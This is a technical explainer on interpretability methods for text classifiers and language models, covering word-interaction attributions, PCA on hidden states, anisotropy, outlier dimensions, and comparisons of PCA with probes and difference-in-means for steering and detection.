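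Janizek and colleagues also compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions explain the disagreement far better than two lists of word scores could, though this is only one example sentence.

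The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A 25-word text has 300 pairs of words and 2,300 triples, while a 512-word review has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. Exact methods need even more computation. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the standard formula for one index, Faithful Shapley Interactions, requires the model's output for every subset of features, as exact Shapley values do. Attention weights would take little computation to use instead, but *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* found only weak and inconsistent correlations between them and Shapley interaction values in a preliminary look at sample sentences.

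Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reduce the computation by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They choose the masks so that a decoding algorithm from telecommunications can identify the important groups without testing every group. In "Her acting never fails to impress", additive methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX identified the double negative as a unit. SPEX handles about 1,000 features, and on long inputs it reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than additive methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the comparison with human annotations is awkward because people marked words, not interactions between them.

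SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. In the models Butler and colleagues examined, when a large group of words interacted strongly, its smaller subgroups usually did too, and they used this pattern to cut the number of runs to about a tenth. With few runs, SPEX was often worse than LASSO at finding influential features, so an additive explanation can be the better choice in that case. On film reviews, matching the accuracy of the full method took about 200 interaction terms, which is a lot for a person to read.

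Restricting the groups to grammatical phrases shortens the list. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, scored the phrases in a parse tree for a BERT model that detects hate speech. The scores for single words agreed better with human annotations than SHAP's and IG's did (the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.81, against 0.77 and 0.75), but they were less faithful to the model. Scores are never negative, and a phrase must score at least as much as its parts combined. The method can therefore mark "not good" as important but can't show that "not" reverses "good".

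## What does PCA show about a classifier's hidden states, and what does it leave out?

PCA finds directions in the hidden states instead of scoring words, so it doesn't have to divide credit between "not" and "good". Researchers then have to work out what those directions mean and whether the classifier uses them.

### From hidden states to components

To apply PCA to a review classifier, a researcher takes these steps:

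1. Run $n$ reviews through the classifier and save the hidden states after one layer.
2. Reduce each review to a single vector $h_i$, either by picking one token, such as BERT's classification token, or by averaging over all tokens.
3. Subtract the mean vector $\bar h$ from every $h_i$.
4. Compute the covariance matrix, which for BERT-base has 768 rows and 768 columns:

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)(h_i - \bar h)^\top$$

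5. Find the eigenvectors of $S$ and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
6. Project each review onto the components it needs: its score on component $v_k$ is $v_k \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, explain why eigenvectors are the answer. The variance of the scores along a direction $v$ of length 1 is $v^\top S v$, and maximising it gives the equation $Sv = \lambda v$. The solutions are the eigenvectors of $S$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its eigenvector. The share of the total variance that component $k$ explains is therefore

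$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_{768}}$$

The first $q$ principal components reconstruct the centred hidden states with the lowest squared error possible with $q$ directions, but the reconstruction may not preserve the classifier's predictions.

### High variance without class information

PCA doesn't use the labels, so its first component can be useless for telling the classes apart. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and half of the reviews are positive. The first number has a variance of 100 and the same distribution in both classes. It might reflect the length of the review. The second has a mean of 1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its variance is 2, half from the spread within the classes and half from the gap between them. If the two numbers are uncorrelated, they are also the two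 principal components:

| Component | Variance | Share of variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 98% | 0.50 |
| Second | 2 | 2% | 0.92 |

If the second number is normally distributed within each class, its value for a random positive review minus its value for a random negative one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. This difference is above zero with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

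Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that principal components with larger eigenvalues don't necessarily contain more information about the distance between two groups. In one of Chang's examples, the information was in the components with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called it a misconception that components with small eigenvalues are very rarely useful for prediction.

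PCA doesn't use the classifier's weights either. If the logit is a linear function of the vector, $c \cdot h + b$, its variance across reviews is

$$c^\top S c = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(c \cdot v_k)^2$$

With $c = (0, 3)$ in the example, the first component contributes $100 \times 0 = 0$ to the logit's variance and the second contributes $2 \times 9 = 18$. All the variation in the logit therefore comes from the component with 2% of the hidden-state variance. This calculation needs no extra model runs, but it is exact only if the logit is a linear function of the chosen vector, which is not the case for vectors from the earlier layers of a transformer.

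Trained networks show the same mismatch. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

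A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, which matched the easy feature but did not reveal the hard one. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network still predicted the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance. It stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Features present in half of the examples explained more variance than equally difficult ones present in a tenth. Some combinations of architecture and training settings reversed the bias.

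### What each use of PCA assumes

A scatter plot of the first two components is useful only if the difference of interest is among the two largest sources of variation. Separate clusters show that the hidden states differ between the classes, but overlap shows very little, because a third component might separate the classes perfectly. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses such plots only as illustrations, and checks whether the first component is related to the length of the vectors.

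Using a single component to represent a concept requires a stronger assumption, that the concept causes more variation in the chosen texts than anything else does. Researchers can make this more likely by choosing texts that differ mainly in that concept. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used sentences from one template that differed only in a few positive or negative words. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the first component at the adjective had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the difference between the average positive and negative vectors. On ordinary reviews, which also vary in length, topic and style, the first component might represent something else.

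The PCA baseline in AXBENCH doesn't meet this assumption, because Wu and colleagues applied PCA only to texts that contained the concept. Subtracting the mean of these texts removes what they have in common, so the first component shows how they differ from each other. For the concept "Golden Gate Bridge", it might separate travel writing from engineering reports.

Researchers can also treat a set of components as concepts, as Interpreto allows. This assumes that each component stands for one concept and that the discarded components don't matter. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested the second assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using two-layer transformers trained to match brackets. They simplified each model by projecting the second layer's keys and queries onto their top singular vectors, which are closely related to principal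 components. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A set of components can therefore look complete on the texts used to find it and still omit something the model needs for other texts.

### Linear artificial tomography: PCA on differences

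Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced linear artificial tomography (LAT), which applies PCA to differences between hidden states. For a concept such as truthfulness, it works as follows:

1. Insert each text into a prompt that ends with a phrase such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Save the hidden state of the last token.
3. Group the texts into pairs, subtract one hidden state from the other, and scale each difference to length 1.
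4. Take the first principal component of the differences as the "reading vector".
5. Score a new text by the dot product of its hidden state with this vector.

LAT's advantage over ordinary PCA depends on how the hidden states are paired. If the pairs are random, the difference between two independent hidden states has covariance $2S$, where $S$ is the covariance of a single state. This doubles all the variances but leaves the components the same, so LAT differs from ordinary PCA only in scaling the differences to length 1. In that case, the prompt has to make the concept the main source of variation.

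Subtracting one member of a matched pair from the other can cancel unwanted variation. In the two-number example, suppose we pair each positive review with a negative one of similar length and choose the order of subtraction at random. Before scaling, the differences have a variance of 6 along the class direction, which is the squared gap between the classes (4) plus 1 from each review. If the first number has a correlation of $\rho$ within pairs, its difference has a variance of $200(1-\rho)$. This is below 6 only if $\rho$ is above 0.97, so even fairly well-matched pairs could give the wrong component.

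The random order matters because PCA subtracts the mean. If every difference is positive minus negative, subtracting the mean removes the shift the researcher is looking for. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which all pairs differ by the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so the first component is undefined, even though their average is exactly the right vector.

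Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing every second difference when they study functions such as honesty, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives each difference a random sign. One of the two versions in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing models' hidden states, subtracts each pair's midpoint from both vectors. Each pair then contributes half its difference, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the mean is zero and subtracting it doesn't remove the shift.

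Zou and colleagues tested three LLaMA-2-Chat models on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, which cover common misconceptions. Average accuracy was 32% when they chose the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Choosing by LAT score raised it to between 57% and 61%, depending on the texts used to find the direction. The direction therefore contains information about truthfulness, but Zou and colleagues classify such results as correlational because they don't show that the model uses the direction to produce its answers.

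### Sign, number, scale and right angles

If $v$ is a principal component, so is $-v$. With the wrong sign, the second component in the example has an AUROC of 0.08 instead of 0.92. *EasySteer* chooses the sign that gives texts with the concept a higher average score. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes choosing it by majority vote over labelled examples at each layer. Zou and colleagues call their method unsupervised, but they also use labels to choose the sign and the best layer (25 labelled examples in one of the TruthfulQA tests).

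PCA also doesn't determine how many components to keep. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of the variance as a common but subjective cut-off. In the two-number example, a cut-off of 70% or even 95% would keep only the first component and discard all information about the class.

Rescaling the numbers changes the components. If a researcher divides both numbers in the example by their standard deviations, each has a variance of 1 and explains 50% of the total. PCA then cannot rank them, and any pair of perpendicular directions is an equally good answer. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, also describes this general rule for equal eigenvalues. The choice of scale matters for transformers because a few of the numbers in a hidden state can be far larger than the rest.

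PCA components are always at right angles to each other, even when the directions that represent concepts are not. Suppose two independent concepts, "positive" and "formal", each have a variance of 1 along directions whose cosine similarity is 0.6. PCA returns the sum and the difference of the two directions, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. The first component explains 80% of the variance and has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both concepts. A high score on the first component could therefore mean that a text is positive, formal or both.

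### Directions that use the labels

Difference-in-means subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other:

$$\Delta\mu = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

Taking the difference between the class averages fixes the direction's sign and doesn't require pairs. In the two-number example, the true difference is (0, 2), which points along the useful direction, but noise in the first number can distort the estimate. With 50 reviews per class, the difference between the two averages of that number has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200/50} = 2$, as large as the real gap in the second number. An error of that size would make the estimated direction (2, 2), which has an AUROC of only 0.56. With 5,000 reviews per class, a typical error is 0.2, and the AUROC rises to 0.84.

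A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict the label from the hidden state, and its weights form a direction. The Fisher discriminant is closely related and has an exact formula, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. It gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely. If the estimated difference is (2, 2) and $\Sigma_W$ is known, dividing by the variances of 100 and 1 gives (0.02, 2), which has an AUROC of 0.92. In practice, researchers also have to estimate thousands of variances and correlations, often from only a few hundred texts.

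A probe can show that the label is predictable from the hidden state, but not that the classifier uses that information. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between a regularised Fisher discriminant and difference-in-means on three language models. They used each direction to detect truthfulness or the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and added it to the hidden states to change the model's output. To make the comparison fair, they scaled each added direction so that all of them changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

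In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that changed the output most were closer to difference-in-means than the best detectors were. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than difference-in-means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when detection and steering used the same kind of text.

Im and Li compared difference-in-means with PCA by adding directions to the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Difference-in-means was the most accurate on all seven behaviours they tested. For refusing requests, it reached 90%, compared with 80% for a trained classifier's direction and 64% for PCA on differences. But their formula for PCA on differences doesn't reverse the sign of any differences, so centring may have removed much of the shift between negative and positive vectors. They also proved that difference-in-means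 minimises the average squared distance between the shifted negative vectors and their positive partners. Any average has this property, and it doesn't guarantee the largest effect on the output.

### Removing a component or moving along it

A component becomes evidence about a classifier when changing it changes the output. One test removes the differences between texts along a component $v$ of length 1:

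$$h' = h - \big(v \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\,v$$

The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. In the two-number example, with logit weights (0, 3), removing the first component changes no prediction, although that component accounts for 98% of the variance. Removing the second gives every review the same logit.

Subtracting $\bar h$ sets each text's score along $v$ to the average score, whereas Zou and colleagues' version of this projection sets it to zero. If the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 1, setting the score to zero moves every text about 50 standard deviations, and the output may change only because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they have processed before.

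Another test moves the hidden state along the component. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, swap scores between two texts, which keeps them within a realistic range. If $h_b$ comes from "The author near the senators" and $h_s$ from "The authors near the senators", the new vector is

$$h_b' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

If $v$ encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should now predict "are" instead of "is". Tigges and colleagues ran the same kind of test on sentiment. The table shows results for Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The grammar column gives the average shift in log odds towards the other text's next word. The sentiment columns give the average change in the logit difference between positive and negative words, where 100% is a complete switch. Distributed alignment search trains a direction specifically to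 change the output.

| Direction | Grammar | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 9.95 | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 2.91 | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 62.7% | 17.8% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In all three tests, the first component had a far larger effect than a random direction, but a smaller one than the directions found with labels. Conditions were favourable for PCA because the texts used to find the directions differed in little besides the feature of interest. In the grammar results, a form of the Fisher discriminant scored only 0.27. Its training set had 400 examples per task, probably too few to estimate the covariance well.

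Distributed alignment search can also find directions that make a model produce arbitrary answers, so its high scores warrant some caution. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for this, the method scored 2.48 on the grammar tasks, below the linear probe (3.79) and difference-in-means (2.85) but above PCA (1.50).

A classifier may still use a component even if removing it has no effect. Two directions could carry the same information, and a later layer could respond to whichever is stronger, so removing either one would change almost nothing. In a clearer case, Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden state along the direction for the hard feature, which reversed the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answers for the easy one. Reversing the hard feature's answers took a smaller movement than reversing the easy feature's, because the hard feature had less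 variance.

An effect on the output also doesn't show that a researcher has named a component correctly. In the example with "positive" and "formal", moving along the first component would change a sentiment classifier's output even if the classifier ignored formality. To find out which concept is responsible, the researcher would have to move along each concept's direction separately, and PCA doesn't provide those directions.

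## Why do transformer representations mislead PCA?

In the two-number example, the first component held 98% of the variance and no information about the class. Variance is just as concentrated in some layers of real transformers. Each hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, but in one of the model's middle layers two principal components account for 98% of the variance. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained classifiers to recognise which of ten languages a text was in. The classifiers did no better than guessing when given only those leading components, but identified the language easily from the full hidden states.

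Transformer representations mislead PCA because they are anisotropic, meaning that a model's vectors tend to crowd into a few directions. Some of these directions are single dimensions (individual numbers in the hidden state), and others mix many dimensions, as principal components usually do.

### Two kinds of crowding

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words:

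$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}\right]$$

$A$ is close to 0 if the vectors spread evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. Ethayarajh found that the vectors were not evenly spread in any layer of BERT, GPT-2 or ELMo, an older language model.

A high $A$ doesn't necessarily cause problems for PCA, because PCA subtracts the mean first. Suppose a model has 768 uncorrelated dimensions, and 767 of them have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The last dimension could be unusual in two ways:

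| Last dimension | Average cosine | Its share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 100, standard deviation 1 | 0.93 | 0.13% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 100 | 0 | 93% |

If one dimension has a mean of 100, all vectors point in nearly the same direction, but centring removes this shared direction. If the dimension instead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, half the vectors point one way and half the other, so their cosine similarities average zero. Centring then changes nothing, and the first principal component is almost exactly that dimension. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) makes the same distinction between a constant offset and a large variance.

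Real models with the same average cosine can differ in how many components their variance is spread across. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model. But two components account for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B requires 3,477 of its 4,096.

Measures based on the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the covariance matrix are therefore more useful for PCA. One is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions that the vectors use:

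$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, is 768 if all 768 eigenvalues are equal. It falls to 1.16 if one dimension has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the largest eigenvalue by the smallest. That ratio is unreliable because the smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate and partly depends on a constant added to keep it above zero.

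### Where the large directions come from

A shared mean was the first source that researchers described in detail. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) studied word2vec, GloVe and similar models, which give each word one fixed vector. The word vectors shared a nonzero mean, whose length was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. After they subtracted this mean, about 8 of 300 directions still held much of the remaining variation. The top two were closely related to word frequency.

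In transformer representations, a few dimensions have very large values. Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens into a contribution from each dimension. In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 dimensions contributed 88% of the total. When they removed it and recalculated the similarities, the new values explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. In the last layer of XLNet, another transformer, one dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. These dimensions were strongly correlated with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

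Researchers disagree about why outlier dimensions form. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, attribute them to uneven word frequency in the training data and call this the consensus. Holmström and colleagues list other proposed causes of anisotropy, including the attention mechanism and Adam, the standard algorithm for training these models.

Centring removes only what all the vectors have in common:

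| Source | What centring removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mean | All of it | Nothing |
| Dimension with a large, steady value | Nearly all of it | Its small variation |
| Dimension with large, varying values | Its average | The variation, which can dominate PCA |
| Word frequency | The average effect | Differences between common and rare words |
| Position | All of it, if every vector comes from the same position | Differences between positions, if the vectors come from several |

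The effect of position therefore depends on how researchers collect the vectors. A few tokens can have values about 1,000 times the average in one dimension. These massive activations occur only at certain positions or for certain tokens, such as the first token or a punctuation mark. Suppose a researcher pools all the tokens of many 100-token texts. The first token of each text has a value of 1,000 in one dimension, and every other value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With 4,096 dimensions, the share of the variance in the large one is

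$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1000^2 + 1}{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1000^2 + 4096} \approx 71\%$$

The first component then mainly separates first tokens from the rest. If the researcher averages the tokens of each text instead, the large value contributes $1000/n$ to the average of a text with $n$ tokens, which is 20 for a 50-token review and 5 for a 200-token one. The first component then measures review length. If the researcher uses only BERT's classification token, every vector comes from the same position, and centring removes the effect of position.

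Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This prevents any single dimension from dominating, but it doesn't help if many dimensions vary together. Suppose 100 of 768 standardised dimensions reflect word frequency, and each pair of them has a correlation of 0.5. Their shared direction has a variance of $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$, which is 6.6% of the total and about 50 times the variance of a single dimension.

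### How lopsided are newer models?

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured how variance is spread across dimensions in eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the dimension with the most variance held about 9% of the total (1% to 17% across models), and the top five held about 19% (4% to 31%). In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each would hold about 0.02% if the variance were spread evenly. The first principal component must hold at least as much variance as the top dimension, because that dimension is one of the directions PCA could return.

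These averages come from centred hidden states, by default from the last layer. The middle layers are much worse, with the variance in all eight models lying in essentially one direction. Massive activations could explain this, since they are most common in middle layers and the researchers pooled tokens from different positions.

Chakraborty and colleagues also capped the values of the five largest dimensions at three standard deviations. This didn't change how the models ranked on participation ratio, and they concluded that outlier dimensions do not drive the measure. But this test can only rule out an effect of rare spikes, not of dimensions that vary widely across all tokens. If a dimension's values follow a normal distribution, only about 0.3% of them lie beyond three standard deviations, so the cap hardly changes the dimension, however large its variance.

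Anisotropy varies widely between models, and age and size alone do not explain the differences. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 text encoders and found that GPT-2, from 2019, was the most anisotropic, with one of its 768 dimensions holding 41% of the variance. Multilingual BERT, which is slightly older, had well-spread embeddings. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input layers of six modern models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest.

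Further training can also change how many components are needed to capture most of the variance. At the layer Holmström and colleagues examined, BLOOM-560M needed 20 components to reach 98% of the variance before instruction tuning and only two afterward. Researchers who fine-tune a classifier therefore can't rely on measurements of the original model.

### Does the model use its largest dimensions?

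Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not have a correspondingly large effect on the model's predictions. They set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted words changed.

Newer models often depend more on outlier dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its typical value ranked in the top 1% of all last-layer values by absolute size. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. Setting these to zero reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% for Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% for Pythia-12B, but OPT-13B and Gemma-9B lost almost no accuracy. Removing the same number of random dimensions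 never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

In most of the models, these dimensions make common words more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The other dimensions normally outweigh this effect when a rarer word fits better.

PCA could miss a dimension that makes the model favour common words. If the dimension is always close to 50 and its output weight is 0.1 higher for "the" than for "actor", it gives "the" an advantage of about 5 logits over "actor" in every text. PCA subtracts the mean, so no component shows this constant value. If the value varies, a component may reflect how common the next word is likely to be, which has little to do with whether a review is positive.

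*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports an even larger effect for Qwen3-8B. Masking the most critical dimension reduced performance by an average of 51.3% across the subjects of a multiple-choice test. Of thousands of dimensions, this was the one whose masking did the most damage, so the result doesn't describe large dimensions in general.

The most direct evidence for text classifiers comes from Rudman and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight models on five two-class tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews in SST-2. They then classified each text using only the dimension with the highest variance, according to whether the text's value was above or below a threshold. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

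| Model | SST-2, full model | SST-2, one dimension | Five tasks, full model | Five tasks, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5% | 92.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| ALBERT | 91.9% | 84.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| BERT | 91.9% | 77.6% | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 94.4% | 63.9% | 88.2% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT | 90.1% | 54.4% | 80.5% | 63.9% |

In GPT-2, a single dimension classified reviews almost as well as the full model, but the corresponding dimension in DistilBERT was close to useless. Even within one model, the dimension with the most variance can be the wrong one to choose. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, using only BERT's highest-variance dimension lost more than a fifth of the full model's accuracy, while using only the fifth-highest lost just 0.56%.

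Rudman and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that outlier dimensions store knowledge about the task. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that fine-tuning pushes the two classes apart, which adds variance to every dimension along which they separate. This would also explain why dimensions with more variance tended to classify better. It helps when running PCA on a fine-tuned classifier, because the class difference may well be in the first few components.

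### Deleting the top components

Mu and Viswanath proposed subtracting the mean of the word vectors and then removing the top principal components, about one for every 100 dimensions. The processed vectors matched human judgements of word similarity better, by 2.3% on average. They report gains on all seven datasets, but their results include one decline, from 76.96 to 74.36 for GloVe on the smallest dataset. Text classifiers that used the processed vectors were more accurate in 34 of 40 settings.

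Parupudi repeated the deletion on sentence vectors from 19 transformer encoders and measured how well cosine similarity ranked sentence pairs by whether they meant the same thing. Nine of the encoders had more than 1% of their variance in one dimension, and the other ten spread it more evenly. Deleting the top ten components raised the average rank correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 for the first group but lowered it by 0.014 for the second.

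On crowded encoders, other similarity measures normally beat cosine because a single large dimension distorts them less. When Parupudi deleted the top components, this lead shrank by 87%, compared with only 10% when he deleted ten random directions as a control, so the top components caused most of the distortion. But they also contained useful information in the well-spread encoders, and the test can't rule out that they contained some in the crowded ones too.

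Deleting the top components can be a serious mistake in a classifier. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) analysed toxic and safe texts with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 50 components held 47% of the variance for toxic texts and 40% for safe ones. The first 28 accounted for 90% of the power to separate the two groups, and the first two contributed a disproportionate share. Separating power was measured as a variance, which favours large components, so it may be less concentrated in the top components than these figures suggest. Even so, deleting those components would probably remove much of the signal under study.

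Zang and colleagues argue that the leading components contain a model's core meaning, while the many small ones are mostly noise. They compared 18 language models using scores calculated from the eigenvalues. A score that gave large eigenvalues more weight had a rank correlation of 0.917 with the models' abilities, compared with 0.445 for one based on the logarithms of all the eigenvalues. These correlations compare whole models, so they don't test what any component encodes. Calling a component noise because its eigenvalue is small is also circular.

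### Ten languages and two components

Holmström and colleagues tested what the low-variance components contain. They used 1,012 sentences, each translated into ten languages, and 21 models from five families. At every layer, they trained three linear probes to identify the language: one on the full hidden state, one on the top components that together hold 98% of the variance, and one on the remaining components. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

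Accuracy with the full hidden state was at least 96% at every layer of every model. The table covers six of the models. The cosines and component counts come from the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, and the last column shows the lowest accuracy across the middle layers.

| Model | Average cosine | Dimensions | Components for 98% of variance | Accuracy with those components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
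| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 4,096 | 2 | Near 10% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2,048 | 2 | Near 10% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 4,096 | 2 | Near 10% |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 1,024 | 20 | 77% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 2,048 | 1,702 | Close to the full state |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 4,096 | 3,477 | Close to the full state |

In the affected layers of the first three models, the remaining components held at most 2% of the variance but predicted the language with 96% to 99% accuracy. The affected layers included layers 7 to 19 of BLOOM-7.1B and layers 1 to 28 of SmolLM3-3B, which has 36. The method always kept at least two components, so in some layers a single component may already have held 98% of the variance.

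The comparison is uneven because one probe used two numbers and another used thousands. Two numbers would make it hard to separate ten languages even if both were informative. But accuracy at the level of guessing means that the two leading components contain almost no information about language that a linear probe can use. The high accuracy of the probe on the remaining components shows that the leading components can hold 98% of the variance while the information that distinguishes the languages lies in the rest.

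Language identity may not have moved at all, although Holmström and colleagues describe it as "relocated, not destroyed". Suppose the hidden states in one layer have a total variance of 100, half of it in directions that distinguish languages. If the next layer adds one unrelated direction with a variance of 5,000 and changes nothing else, that direction holds $5000/5100 = 98.04\%$ of the variance. It passes the cut-off alone, so PCA discards all the directions that encode language, even though they are unchanged.

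Discarding low-variance components also distorted a published measure of whether a model represents its languages in a shared way. The measure projects tokens onto the components that explain 98% of the variance and counts how many look more typical of a foreign language than of their own. A high count is supposed to indicate sharing. Qwen3-8B scored 0.90, but the projection had dropped the components that could have distinguished its languages. XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03, about the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on English tasks and tested them in other languages, XGLM-4.5B's task score was 0.55, much closer to BLOOM-7.1B's (0.60) than to OPT-6.7B's (0.41).

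Anisotropy does not necessarily harm the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the most crowded representations and also transferred best between languages. The study covers only models that read text from left to right, so BERT-style classifiers may behave differently.

### Simple features and distracting ones

Variance is a poor guide even without outlier dimensions. In the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained, an easy feature took up far more of the variance than a hard one that the networks had learned equally well. No single dimension causes this gap, so deleting or rescaling outlier dimensions wouldn't close it.

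The same bias could affect sentiment classifiers. The hard feature depended on four inputs, and changing any one of them reversed the answer, much as adding "not" reverses the effect of "good". If the bias carries over to text, the presence of "good" would dominate the leading components, while its combination with "not" would appear only in smaller ones.

Unrelated words in a prompt can also dominate the first principal component. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tested methods that look for a model's knowledge without using labels, including PCA on differences between hidden states. For each film review, they wrote one prompt that called it positive and one that called it negative, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. They also added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each review's prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter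 model Chinchilla, the first component tended to separate the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts instead of the positive reviews from the negative ones. A probe trained with labels still found the sentiment. When the prompt in another test included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods tended to recover her opinion.

This is surprising, because both prompts for a review contain the same extra word and subtraction should cancel it. It cancels only if the word adds the same vector to both hidden states. If the word changes how the model represents the answer "positive" compared with "negative", part of its effect remains. Suppose each difference is

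$$\Delta = s\,a + w\,b$$

where $s$ is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, $w$ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the directions $a$ and $b$ are at right angles. If $a$ has a length of 1 and $b$ a length of 2, their variances are 1 and 4. The first component is $b$, with 80% of the variance, and its AUROC for sentiment is 0.5. Matched pairs can therefore fail even when the two prompts differ in nothing except the answer.

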